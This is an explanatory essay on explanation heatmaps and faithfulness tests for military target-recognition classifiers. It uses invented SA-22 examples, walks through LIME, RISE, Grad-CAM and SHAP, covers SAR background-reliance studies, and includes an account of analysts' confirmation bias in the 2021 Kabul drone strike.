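If the operator saw only the frame that the classifier used, they would see a genuine SA-22 and confirm it, and the system would attach that confirmation to a track that now follows the lorry. A clearer picture makes this mistake more likely, because it makes the operator more confident in a judgement about a vehicle the track no longer follows. The operator needs to see both the classified frame and the current one, with their times and any period in between when the object was out of sight. Optical zoom needs the same check, because the camera can only zoom in on whatever the track is following now.

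### The Kabul strike of August 2021

Observers can keep the right object in view for hours and still misread what they see. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed three men and seven children, all civilians. The official findings concern people interpreting drone video, not an automatic classifier.

Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). In a briefing transcript published by U.S. Central Command (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie said intelligence reports had warned that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla and had linked one compound to the planners. He said as many as six drones were watching the compound when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. and its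 occupants collected a bag.

The observers followed the car for eight hours. They saw men unload bags and jugs at a building that the military later learned housed an aid organisation's office. In the afternoon they saw men load items, which the observers took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, and at 4:53 a missile hit it.

A journalist asked McKenzie whether the observers had confused one Corolla with another. He replied that they had picked this car because of its movements at the suspected compound and had tracked it all day. They had also identified the type of car correctly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, thought the mistake was probably in connecting the intelligence to that particular house and car.

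Said found that the analysts then showed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. They found the bag suspicious because it was a computer bag, like one used in the airport attack. The strike produced a fireball, which the team reported as a secondary explosion, and this seemed to prove them right. Investigators later decided that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. A sharper image might have shown what the men were loading, but not that the driver was an aid worker.

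Better images might have made the children easier to see. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that footage from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. McKenzie said a later review found a few partly hidden figures who were briefly visible. The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians* describes the released footage as hard to make out at times, though a colour video with slightly more detail than the black-and-white one showed children outside. That detail would have helped only if somebody had been watching the compound as well as the car. The drone crews could pass on what they saw only through a chat function.

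McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, but also said that "extreme time pressure" had ruled out longer observation. His timeline helps reconcile them. The observers had eight hours to form a judgment about the car, but only about two minutes between its arrival at the last compound and the missile's impact to check who else was there. The full investigation is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how the observers divided their attention in those two minutes. The inspector general recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during a strike, and a review of how crews check for civilians beforehand.

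## How the highlights are computed

Koch wants the magnified image to highlight the elements that the system recognised. Software can calculate highlights in several ways, but the most common of them cannot show that the system recognised anything in particular. The simplest method is occlusion, which covers part of the image, runs the classifier again and measures how far the score falls.

### Hiding one region at a time

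In an invented example, a classifier gives an unaltered image of an SA-22 a score of 0.83. An engineer then covers four regions of the image with a grey patch, one at a time, and notes the new score each time.

| Hidden region | New score | Drop | Share of all drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch tubes | 0.41 | 0.42 | 49% |
| Radar | 0.60 | 0.23 | 27% |
| Cab | 0.80 | 0.03 | 4% |
| Surrounding ground | 0.66 | 0.17 | 20% |

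To make a heatmap, the software colours each region according to its drop. The launch tubes might be deep red, the radar orange, the ground yellow and the cab almost clear.

The highlighted regions are usually computed rather than outlined by hand. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the whole image and recorded the classifier's output at each position, to find out whether the classifier had located the object or was just using its surroundings. In the invented example, the classifier uses both, but the ground affects its output far more than the cab does.

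The colours don't show how large the drops in score were. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) divides the finished map by its total, as in the last column of the table. If every drop were a tenth as large, the shares and the heatmap would be the same, even though hiding the launch tubes would barely change the score. An operator can tell these cases apart only if the display also shows the scores.

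The drops also need not add up to the score. The four in the table add up to 0.85, which is more than the whole score. In other cases the total is far too small. This can happen when a classifier needs to see only one of the SA-22's two cannons. If the score is 0.80 with either cannon hidden and 0.40 with both hidden, occlusion gives each cannon a drop of 0.03 and leaves both almost uncoloured, even though hiding both more than halves the score.

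### Hiding many regions at random

LIME, the method used in the FCAS demonstrator, deals with this by hiding several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any kind of classifier. For an image it works like this:

1. The software divides the image into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. It makes many copies of the image and greys out a random selection of segments in each.
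3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for one type, such as SA-22.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a linear model, a formula that predicts the score by adding up one number for each visible segment. These numbers determine the colours.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model that makes the following sum as small as possible:

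ξ(*x*) = argmin [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ], over all *g* in *G*

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*) ]²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The original image |
| *f* | The classifier's score for the chosen type |
| *z* | An altered copy of the image |
| *z′* | A list of ones and zeros recording which segments are visible in that copy |
| *g* | A linear model that predicts the score from *z′* |
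| *G* | The set of all such models |
| πₓ(*z*) | The weight of a copy, exp(−*D*² ÷ σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls |
| *L* | The weighted error of *g* in imitating *f* |
| Ω(*g*) | A penalty for complexity, here infinite if *g* uses more than a set number of segments |
| ξ(*x*) | The explanation: the *g* with the smallest sum |

The two-cannon example shows how the linear model differs from occlusion. The four possible images show both cannons, only the left, only the right, or neither. The average score is 0.815 when the left cannon is visible and 0.60 when it is hidden. If all four images have equal weight and the linear model includes a constant, each cannon's coefficient is the difference, 0.215, which is about seven times the drop that occlusion found.

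However, the result depends on σ. If σ is so small that the image with both cannons hidden gets almost no weight, each cannon's number falls to about 0.03. Two engineers who run LIME on the same image and classifier but choose different values of σ could give the operator different heatmaps. Even with identical settings, the software picks its copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this makes LIME's explanations uncertain.

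Camouflage poses a further problem because segments follow colour, and camouflage reduces the difference in colour between a vehicle and the ground. If a sand-coloured tarpaulin and the sand beside it end up in one segment, LIME can only hide them together, so it cannot show which one affected the classifier's output. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that segments cannot explain a classifier that reacts to the tint of a whole photograph. The same would be true of one that reacted to haze.

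Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did away with segments. Their software creates thousands of random masks from a coarse grid of seven by seven cells, each of which is on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the masks to the size of the image, softens their edges and shifts them by a random amount. The value of each pixel is the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

*S*(λ) = E[ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*) | *M*(λ) = 1 ] ≈ Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *Mᵢ*) × *Mᵢ*(λ) ÷ (*N* × E[*M*])

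Here λ is the pixel, *I* the image, *M* a mask with values from 0 (black) to 1 (fully visible), ⊙ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, E an average and *N* the number of masks. In the cannon example, RISE would give pixels in either cannon a value of about 0.82 and pixels that make no difference a value of about 0.71. Every pixel gets a positive value, so only the differences between pixels are informative.

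Petsiuk and colleagues tried RISE on a photograph of several sheep in which a classifier had also found a cow. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training images contained few black sheep. This is a useful clue for an engineer, and the heatmap might also have persuaded a user to reject the "cow" label.

SHAP, a related method, reveals the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each region adds to the score. Revealing a cannon first adds 0.40 and revealing it second adds 0.03, so each cannon gets 0.215. Together the two cannons account for the whole rise from 0.40 to 0.83. Doing this exactly for 40 segments would take about a trillion altered images, so the software uses a sample of them.

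### Using the network's internals

Occlusion, LIME, RISE and SHAP need only a classifier's inputs and outputs. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, still gives this as the main advantage of RISE. The drawback is that the classifier has to run hundreds or thousands of times.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took a shortcut for convolutional neural networks, a common design for image classifiers. Such a network computes feature maps, which are small grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM asks how much the score for a type would rise if the values in a feature map rose slightly. The average over the grid is the importance of that map. The heatmap is the sum of all the maps, each multiplied by its importance:

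αₖ = average over all cells of ∂*y* ÷ ∂*Aₖ*

heatmap = ReLU( Σ αₖ × *Aₖ* )

*Aₖ* is the *k*-th feature map, αₖ is that map's importance, and *y* is the network's score for the type before it is converted to a percentage. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The calculation takes one forward run of the network and part of a backward run. Selvaraju and colleagues say this requires orders of magnitude less computation than occlusion.

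The heatmap is coarse, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells in the networks used. If the magnified image covers 14 metres from side to side, each cell is a metre wide, so the heatmap cannot separate a cannon barrel from the launch tube next to it. Displays usually smooth the grid over the full image, which makes the heatmap look more precise than it is.

ReLU also removes evidence against the label. Suppose a row of side windows on the vehicle lowers the SA-22 score because it suggests a bus. Grad-CAM leaves the windows blank, as if they had no effect, although an operator deciding whether to reject the label would want to know about them. LIME can show such evidence as negative numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues do this for a flu diagnosis, where the absence of fatigue is evidence against flu, but their image examples show only the segments that support the label.

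Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internals. The developers of the FCAS Forum's demonstrator name SHAP and Ablation-CAM as other suitable methods for their black-box model. SHAP would have worked without that access, but Ablation-CAM switches off a network's feature maps to see what changes, so Airbus would have had to run it or provide access.

One way to explain a closed model is to train an open one to imitate it. Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues tried this at the defence company Raytheon, in *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*. They trained a second network to count the engines of aircraft in satellite images, then applied Grad-CAM to it. Some heatmaps marked the wings, tail and engines. Others marked the edge of the image, a single wing or features that seemed irrelevant, and a version for counting tail fins did not appear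 to work properly. Even a good heatmap would show the operator only what the substitute relied on, and two networks can give the same label for different reasons.

### A coloured region is not a recognised radar

None of these methods can justify the part label "Radar" from the 2021 mock-up. The classifier in the occlusion example produces a score for each type of vehicle but none for radars. The radar is named in the table only because the engineer knew where it was, and the classifier contributed only the fall in score from 0.83 to 0.60.

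Many things could cause that fall. To narrow them down, the engineer could replace the radar with a water tank of the same size and outline. If the score stayed near 0.83, the classifier had been responding to a bulky shape behind the cab, and a civilian lorry carrying a water tank might also score highly. If the score fell to 0.60 again, it had been responding to something more specific to the radar, though that could still be a texture or a shadow. The heatmap would look the same whether the classifier was responding to the bulky shape, a texture, a shadow or the radar itself.

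Fel (2024) writes in *Sparks of Explainability* that heatmaps had done little to help people understand classifiers on complex tasks, possibly because a heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relies on but not what it detects there.

### Systems that look for parts

A system can only show that it found a radar if it has a component that looks for radars. *Explainable Part-Based Vehicle Classifier with Spatial Awareness* (2026) describes a vehicle classifier built this way. A detector finds meaningful parts of the vehicle. The software turns these parts and their relative positions into a list of features, and a simple classifier uses the list to work out the vehicle's category.

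A simplified version for the SA-22 could add up points. Say the sum starts at −2.0 and the system adds 2.1 for launch tubes, 1.0 for a radar and 0.5 for a cannon. The total is 1.6, and a standard formula turns this into a score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.6) = 0.83

Without the radar, the total is 0.6 and the score is 0.65. The display can show the radar's exact contribution because the system computes the score from this sum alone. If a tarpaulin covers the load, the detector should find no parts and the score should be low, whereas a heatmap of an ordinary classifier might just colour the tarpaulin.

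To train the part detector, people have to mark the parts in enough images, but designers can then add a new vehicle category by keeping the same detector and changing only the later steps. This would suit an armed force that encounters a new combination of familiar parts, such as an SA-22 on an unfamiliar truck.

A part detector can still be wrong about what it found. If every radar in the training images sat on an SA-22, the detector may have learned to report a radar whenever it sees the outline of that truck. The operator would then see the highlighted radar as evidence for the SA-22 label, when it only repeats the label. To prevent this, the training images need radars on other vehicles and SA-22s with the radar folded or hidden.

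*HullProbe* (2026) instead keeps the existing ship classifier and measures how much it relies on particular parts of a ship by altering those parts. In a further test on cars, a general-purpose model found the parts from prompts such as "windshield", "headlight" and "bumper", so the test needed no specially trained part detector. After correction with a same-class control, most of the influence came from the greenhouse (the upper part of a car, with the windows) and almost none from the wheels and body. A display using this method could state that the score depended on a region that other software labels a radar. That is more than a heatmap offers, although the classifier itself may have responded only to a bulky shape. The general-purpose model would also have to find the radar on an SA-22, and such radars are much rarer in photographs than headlights.

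### Concepts and stored examples

Concept-based methods look for human ideas such as "radar" in a network's internal values. The review by Stramandinoli and colleagues covers several, starting with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). An engineer runs images with and without radars through the network and finds the direction in its internal values that separates the two sets. TCAV then checks how often a small step in that direction raises the SA-22 score. If the score rises for 90 out of 100 SA-22s, the classifier probably uses something connected with radars. This result describes the classifier's general behavior and does not establish that the truck beside the barn has a radar.

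TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected examples for. ACE, a later method, finds candidate concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping those that the network represents similarly. Fel's method, CRAFT, also extracts concepts automatically and estimates how important each one is. A person still has to inspect and name the resulting groups. Stramandinoli and colleagues warn that an automatically discovered concept is not guaranteed to make sense to a person. One group might contain radars, while another might contain dark areas to the left of a wheel.

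Concept bottleneck models build concepts such as radar, cannon and launch tubes into the classifier. The network first scores each concept and then predicts the type from those scores. An operator who can see that there is no radar could set the radar score to zero and watch the label change, which no heatmap allows.

A score called "radar" may also contain information about other things, such as the ground under the radar. During training, the network can learn to give 0.91 for a radar on bare earth and 0.87 for one on tarmac if the difference helps it predict the type. Researchers call this leakage. Setting "radar" to zero then also deletes the information about the ground, so the change in the label no longer shows what the radar contributed. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raises this problem, and *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From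 on CUB* (2026) examines the models on a standard collection of bird photographs.

Prototype networks store patches from training images and classify a new image by how closely its patches match them. The display could show the object behind the cab next to a stored photograph of an SA-22's radar, and the operator could judge whether the two look alike. Nobody has to label parts, because the network selects the prototypes itself.

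The network compares its internal descriptions of the patches, which may include information from elsewhere in the image. A patch with a radar might match the stored one largely because of the cab next to it. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) proposes isolating the parts to get more faithful explanations from vision transformers, a newer type of network. Someone could also tamper with a network designed to be interpretable, a concern behind the adversarial analysis *Birds look like cars* (2025). When the two photographs on the display look nothing alike, the operator at least has a visible reason to doubt the label.

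### Why an SA-22 and not a lorry?

An operator often most needs to catch a particular mistake, such as a civilian lorry labelled as an SA-22. A contrastive highlight marks what distinguishes the two types. Suppose the classifier in the occlusion example also gives "civilian lorry" a score of 0.12, so the SA-22 score is about 6.9 times as high.

| Hidden region | SA-22 | Civilian lorry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
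| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.12 | 6.9 |
| Launch tubes | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| Surrounding ground | 0.66 | 0.10 | 6.6 |

Hiding the launch tubes makes the lorry score higher than the SA-22. Hiding the ground lowers the SA-22's score by a fifth but hardly changes its lead over the lorry, so the ground must have been distinguishing the SA-22 from types other than the lorry. An ordinary heatmap would colour both regions, while a contrastive one would colour only the launch tubes, which the operator should check.

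The closest military example is a scenario in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. A submarine's periscope finds a vessel that the software cannot classify with confidence. The classifier gives 28 per cent to "training ship", which the paper counts as rather civilian, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat", which is military. The officer asks for an analysis and sees two RISE heatmaps, one for each label. The "training ship" heatmap highlights the rigging, and the "patrol boat" heatmap highlights something at the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat.

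The heatmap only highlighted the bow. Settling the matter also took an officer who knows what a harpoon looks like and an image sharp enough to show it. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB chose the picture specially for this scenario, so it shows how the idea is supposed to work, not how often it would work. Two separate heatmaps also don't fully show what distinguishes one label from the other, since a region that supports both labels would be coloured in both.

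Listing the runner-up types takes even less computation. In *PAHD*, Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a classifier for radar images of military vehicles that displays the most influential pixels and the probabilities of the likeliest types. They show two errors: it labelled a BTR70 as a BMP2 (46 per cent for the BMP2, 39 for the BTR70) and a T72 as a BRDM2 (27 per cent for the BRDM2, 25 for the T72). In both cases the correct type ranked second and the marked pixels lay mostly in the background. They report that misclassifications often rely on the background, but do not count how often this happens or how many correct classifications also rely on it.

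Counterfactual images show how a classifier's answer changes when one attribute of an image changes. StylEx, another method in Stramandinoli and colleagues' review, creates them with a generative model. It could draw the same truck without launch tubes and show that the classifier now labels it "lorry". As with AI sharpening, the added detail is invented, so the operator must not mistake the generated image for a view of the vehicle.

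These comparisons are limited to the types that the classifier knows. In *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026) combined a detector for military objects with SHAP highlights. They suggest that the highlights could draw attention to antennas, turrets or weapons that distinguish hostile vehicles from friendly ones. But none of their detector's twelve classes, such as "military_tank" and "civilian_vehicle", separates hostile from friendly. SHAP can only explain scores that the detector produces, so here it cannot show what marks a vehicle as hostile.

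### Explanations in words

Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, could replace the coloured patches with a sentence such as "This is an SA-22, because launch tubes and a radar are visible behind the cab." Text like this is easier to understand than a heatmap, and it names the parts, as Koch wanted. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB outline an assistant for land reconnaissance that supports the operator in a chat.

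The source of a written explanation matters more than its wording. If the designers send the image and the label "SA22 (83%)" to a separate model and ask it for reasons, it will probably describe what an SA-22 usually looks like, because it has no access to the classifier's calculation. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues similarly objected that models trained on human-written justifications do not produce high-fidelity explanations of another model's decision.

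The separate model is more useful if it isn't given the classifier's label. It can then provide a second opinion by listing the parts it finds and naming the vehicle. If it disagrees with the classifier, the operator has a reason to look again. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both models were trained on similar pictures.

Even if a single vision-language model both labels the vehicle and gives the reasons, the reasons are more output and may not match whatever produced the label. RISE can partly check whether they match. Petsiuk and colleagues used it on a model that had described a photograph as a horse and carriage on a city street, and made separate heatmaps for "horse" and "carriage". The same could be done for "radar". If hiding the load bed does not make the word less likely, the model probably wrote "radar" because a radar belongs in a description of an SA-22. The method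 also produced a heatmap for "white", a word they picked arbitrarily, so a heatmap for a word does not show that the thing is there.

### Time, access and labels

This rough comparison of speed assumes a classifier that handles 35 images a second, one after another, which is the rate Al-Omari and colleagues report for their detector on a powerful graphics card. The numbers of runs come from the settings Petsiuk and colleagues used to compare methods.

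| Method | Question it answers | Access to the classifier | Computing time | Extra training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall without this region? | Inputs and scores | 441 runs, 13 seconds | None |
| LIME | How much does each segment add in images like this one? | Inputs and scores | 1,000 runs, 29 seconds | None |
| RISE | How high is the average score when this pixel is visible? | Inputs and scores | 4,000 to 8,000 runs, 2 to 4 minutes | None |
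| Grad-CAM | Where are the internal features that raise the score? | Internal values | One run and part of a run backwards | None |
| Part-based classifier | Which named parts did the system find, and what did each add? | Replaces it | One run | Marked parts |
| TCAV | Does the classifier generally use this concept for this type? | Internal values | Done in advance | Example images of each concept |
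| Concept bottleneck | Which concepts led to this type? | Replaces it | One run | Concepts in each image |
| Prototypes | Which training images do these patches resemble? | Replaces it | One run | None |
| Contrastive heatmap | Why this type and not that one? | As for the underlying method | As for the underlying method | None |
| Separate vision-language model | How would another model describe this image? | None | One run of a large model | None for a ready-made model |

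These times are only a guide, because computers can process many altered images in parallel and hardware has improved much since 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one image. Fel reports a method that halves the computing time of earlier methods. Still, going by these times, even occlusion takes more than twice as long as an SA-22 needs to launch. The FCAS demonstrator avoids the problem because it plays a recorded video and loads its heatmaps from a server. Its developers could compute the heatmaps beforehand, which would not be possible for a real drone.

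Al-Omari and colleagues run detection continuously but use SHAP to compute highlights in only three cases: when the object belongs to a high-priority class such as tanks or artillery, when the detector's confidence is in an uncertain range such as 0.4 to 0.6, or when the operator asks. They call SHAP light enough for real-time defence use, but their figure of 35 images a second is for detection alone, and they do not report how long an explanation takes. They have not yet tested the highlights on operators.

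The choice of triggers also determines which errors the operator is prompted to re-examine. A lorry mislabelled "SA22 (83%)" scores well above the uncertain range, so its score does not trigger a highlight. If air-defence vehicles are not on the priority list either, the operator will see a highlight only if they are suspicious enough to request one.

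## Checking whether the highlights can be believed

An operator who sees a highlight still has to find out whether it marks the evidence the classifier used, whether that evidence was sensible, and whether the object is what it appears to be. In each of the following invented cases, the classifier has labelled a vehicle "SA-22".

| The heatmap marks | The classifier relied on | The object is | What went wrong |
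|---|---|---|---|
| The launch tubes | The launch tubes | An SA-22 | Nothing |
| The launch tubes | The bare ground | An SA-22 | The heatmap is wrong about the classifier |
| The bare ground | The bare ground | A farm lorry | The classifier used poor evidence |
| The launch tubes | The launch tubes | A decoy | The evidence was sensible, but the object is a copy |

The heatmap highlights the launch tubes in three of the four cases, and the operator cannot tell those three apart by looking at it. Only the fourth heatmap, which highlights the ground, gives a visible reason to doubt the label, because it has high faithfulness. Faithfulness is the degree to which a highlight shows what the classifier relied on.

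Doctors face the same problem. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, warn that a heatmap may line up with a lesion even though altering that region hardly changes the classifier's result. A faithful heatmap may also show that the classifier relied on something with no medical meaning.

### Hiding what the heatmap marks

The usual tests of faithfulness hide or reveal parts of the image in the order the heatmap ranks them. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two. The deletion test removes the pixels the heatmap ranks highest first and records the classifier's score after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score falls fast and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a faithful heatmap gives a fast rise and a large area.

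The four regions of the occlusion example are treated here as equal in size, and the scores still missing from it are invented. Heatmap A ranks the regions in the order launch tubes, radar, ground, cab, and heatmap B ranks them in reverse.

| Regions hidden | Score, heatmap A | Score, heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
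| Area under the curve | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The area is the average height of the curve. With *sₖ* for the score after *k* steps and *n* for the number of steps,

area = Σ (*sₖ₋₁* + *sₖ*) ÷ 2*n*

An area of 0.26 has to be compared with the area for a random ranking, which depends on what the software puts in place of the hidden pixels. Poolpol and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on a classifier for breast scans. When they made the network ignore the hidden patches, a random ranking scored 0.512 on deletion and Grad-CAM scored 0.336. When they painted the patches black, the random ranking scored 0.355 and Grad-CAM 0.347, so the test barely separated a good heatmap from a random one. This is probably because painted patches make the image so unlike the training images that the classifier's score drops whatever lies underneath. The way the patches were hidden also changed which method came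 first, though the gaps between the top two were well within the margins of error.

More realistic fills help up to a point. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME with eight plain fills on a photograph that the classifier had labelled "band-aid". LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important segment with any of them, but it did when a generative model painted plausible background into the gaps. However, the same model redrew three hidden rose hips from slivers left at the edges, until the researchers widened the hidden area. A fill that redraws a target's launch tubes in this way would make them look unimportant.

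Even with a good fill, two reasonable measures can disagree. Comprehensiveness is the fall in score when the software hides the marked region, and a large fall counts as good. Sufficiency is the fall when it hides everything else, and a small fall counts as good. Take again a classifier that needs to see only one of the SA-22's two cannons:

| Highlight marks | Score with it hidden | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it visible | Sufficiency |
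|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cannon | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Ground | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

The highlight on the ground scores better on comprehensiveness, while the one on the cannon scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also disagree in this way with a third. They argue that anyone choosing a measure must justify it by the explanation's purpose. An operator who suspects that the marked cannon is really a pipe wants to know whether the label would stay the same without it. Comprehensiveness measures this, so a developer who reports only sufficiency has not answered the operator's question.

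### Running LIME again

LIME chooses its altered copies of the image at random, so a simple check is to run it twice and compare the highlights. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME many times on one case from a table of breast cancer data, and even the three most important features changed order. Using more altered copies makes the result steadier, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) therefore offers indices that measure how stable the results are across repeated runs.

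The breast cancer case was a table of numbers, so it does not show how much a heatmap would change from run to run. For images, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) keeps the segments fixed, compares every pair of runs by Spearman's rank correlation and averages the results. Without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² ÷ [ *n*(*n*² − 1) ]

where *d* is the difference in a segment's rank between two runs and *n* is the number of segments. A high value can hide the change that an operator would notice. Suppose the image has 40 segments, and the top segment swaps places with the tenth. The correlation is still 0.985, although the brightest patch has moved, perhaps from the launch tubes to the ground. Developers should also count how often the brightest segment changes.

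Fixing the random numbers would make the heatmap identical every time, but it would not make it more accurate or reduce changes between video frames. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied gradient-based heatmaps, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel. They found that training a classifier to resist small, deliberate changes to its input made the heatmaps more concentrated and steadier under random noise, but the heatmaps could then change even when the label stayed the same and the scores barely moved.

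Smoothing the network's internal values reduced this side effect, and 65 people rated the smoothed heatmaps as more trustworthy. On one set of photographs, though, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3 per cent with ordinary training to 66.6 per cent with smoothing, so an operator would have seen more convincing heatmaps from a much less accurate classifier.

### Scrambling the classifier

A heatmap should also change if the classifier does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's learned values with random ones, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which draw crisp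 outlines, barely changed when the learned values were replaced.

Those crisp outlines resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness independently of any classifier. An edge detector would trace an SA-22's launch tubes clearly. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging heatmaps by eye can mislead.

Later work cast doubt on using the tests to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task and the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a revised version. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that pure noise scores very well because it never looks the same twice. It also found that Guided Backpropagation beat several gradient methods in tests that hid parts of the image instead. Randomising only the upper layers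 leaves the lower ones intact, and if those already filter out a plain road surface, a faithful heatmap should still leave it unhighlighted.

It is still a bad sign if a heatmap stays the same when the whole network is randomized, but a heatmap that changes has passed only a minimal test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the method to software that locates objects as well as naming them, which is closer to ATR. Only Airbus could have run the test on the FCAS demonstrator, because the other developers had no access to the network's values.

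### Vehicle, shadow and ground in radar images

A faithful heatmap may still reveal poor evidence. The best military studies of this problem use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes collected as the aircraft moves. In these images, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark radar shadow behind it, surrounded by speckled ground that engineers call clutter. The standard set of these images, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and covers ten types of vehicle.

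In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues blacked out the vehicle, the shadow and the background in every combination. They then counted how often the classifier still named the right vehicle type, which guessing would do one time in ten.

| What the classifier could see | All ten types | BTR70 troop carrier | ZSU air-defence vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
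| Everything | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Vehicle and background | 65% | 98% | 72% |
| Vehicle, with or without its shadow | 33–34% | 5–6% | 99% |
| Shadow and background | 27% | 29% | 4% |
| Background only | 23% | 70% | 4% |
| Shadow only | 16% | 2% | 4% |

Although the classifier's overall accuracy was 98 per cent, it identified the BTR70 in 70 per cent of images from which the vehicle was missing, and in only about 5 per cent of images that showed the vehicle without its background. It could identify the ZSU from the vehicle alone.

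Some of these numbers may have explanations other than a flaw in the data. The classifier also scored 97 per cent for a ZIL truck on background alone, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may choose "ZIL" when unsure. Radar shadows are already dark, so blacking them out changes the image less than blacking out the ground, which may make the shadow look less important than it is. Some echoes also bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so the background can hold real information about the vehicle's shape. For the BTR70, though, Belloni and colleagues point to a flaw in MSTAR, where the ground in the test images resembles the ground in the training images for the same vehicle.

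Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the same flaw in eight networks. They used Shapley values, the averages behind SHAP, to divide the score for the correct type among the three regions. Four of the eight show the range:

| Network | Vehicle | Shadow | Background | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 53.2% | 19.7% | 27.1% | 97.2% |
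| A-ConvNet | 44.5% | 19.6% | 35.9% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 36.5% | 25.7% | 37.8% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.4% | 23.0% | 49.7% | 98.2% |

The network with the best test accuracy relied most on the background. In four of the eight networks, the background counted for more than the vehicle. All the scenes were flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the plants affect the echo, so the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's differed between vehicle types. When Li and colleagues evened out that ratio, the networks relied less on the background, but the larger ones still used the texture of the ground.

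*Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports a background share of 55.7 per cent for a network that Li and colleagues had put at 34.2 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the higher one comes from a different experimental setting and from dividing each image into only vehicle and background.

### Why the background fails in a new place

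In the occlusion example, hiding the ground lowered the SA-22 score from 0.83 to 0.66, so seeing the ground multiplied the odds by about 2.5. If it does the same for a farm lorry that would otherwise score 0.40, parking the lorry there raises its score to 0.63. A real SA-22 on snow does not get this increase, and its score is lower still if the training images showed lorries on snow.

Such errors also come in groups. Every lorry in the same yard gets the same boost to its score, so five "SA-22" labels there are not five independent findings, though an operator might read them as a battery.

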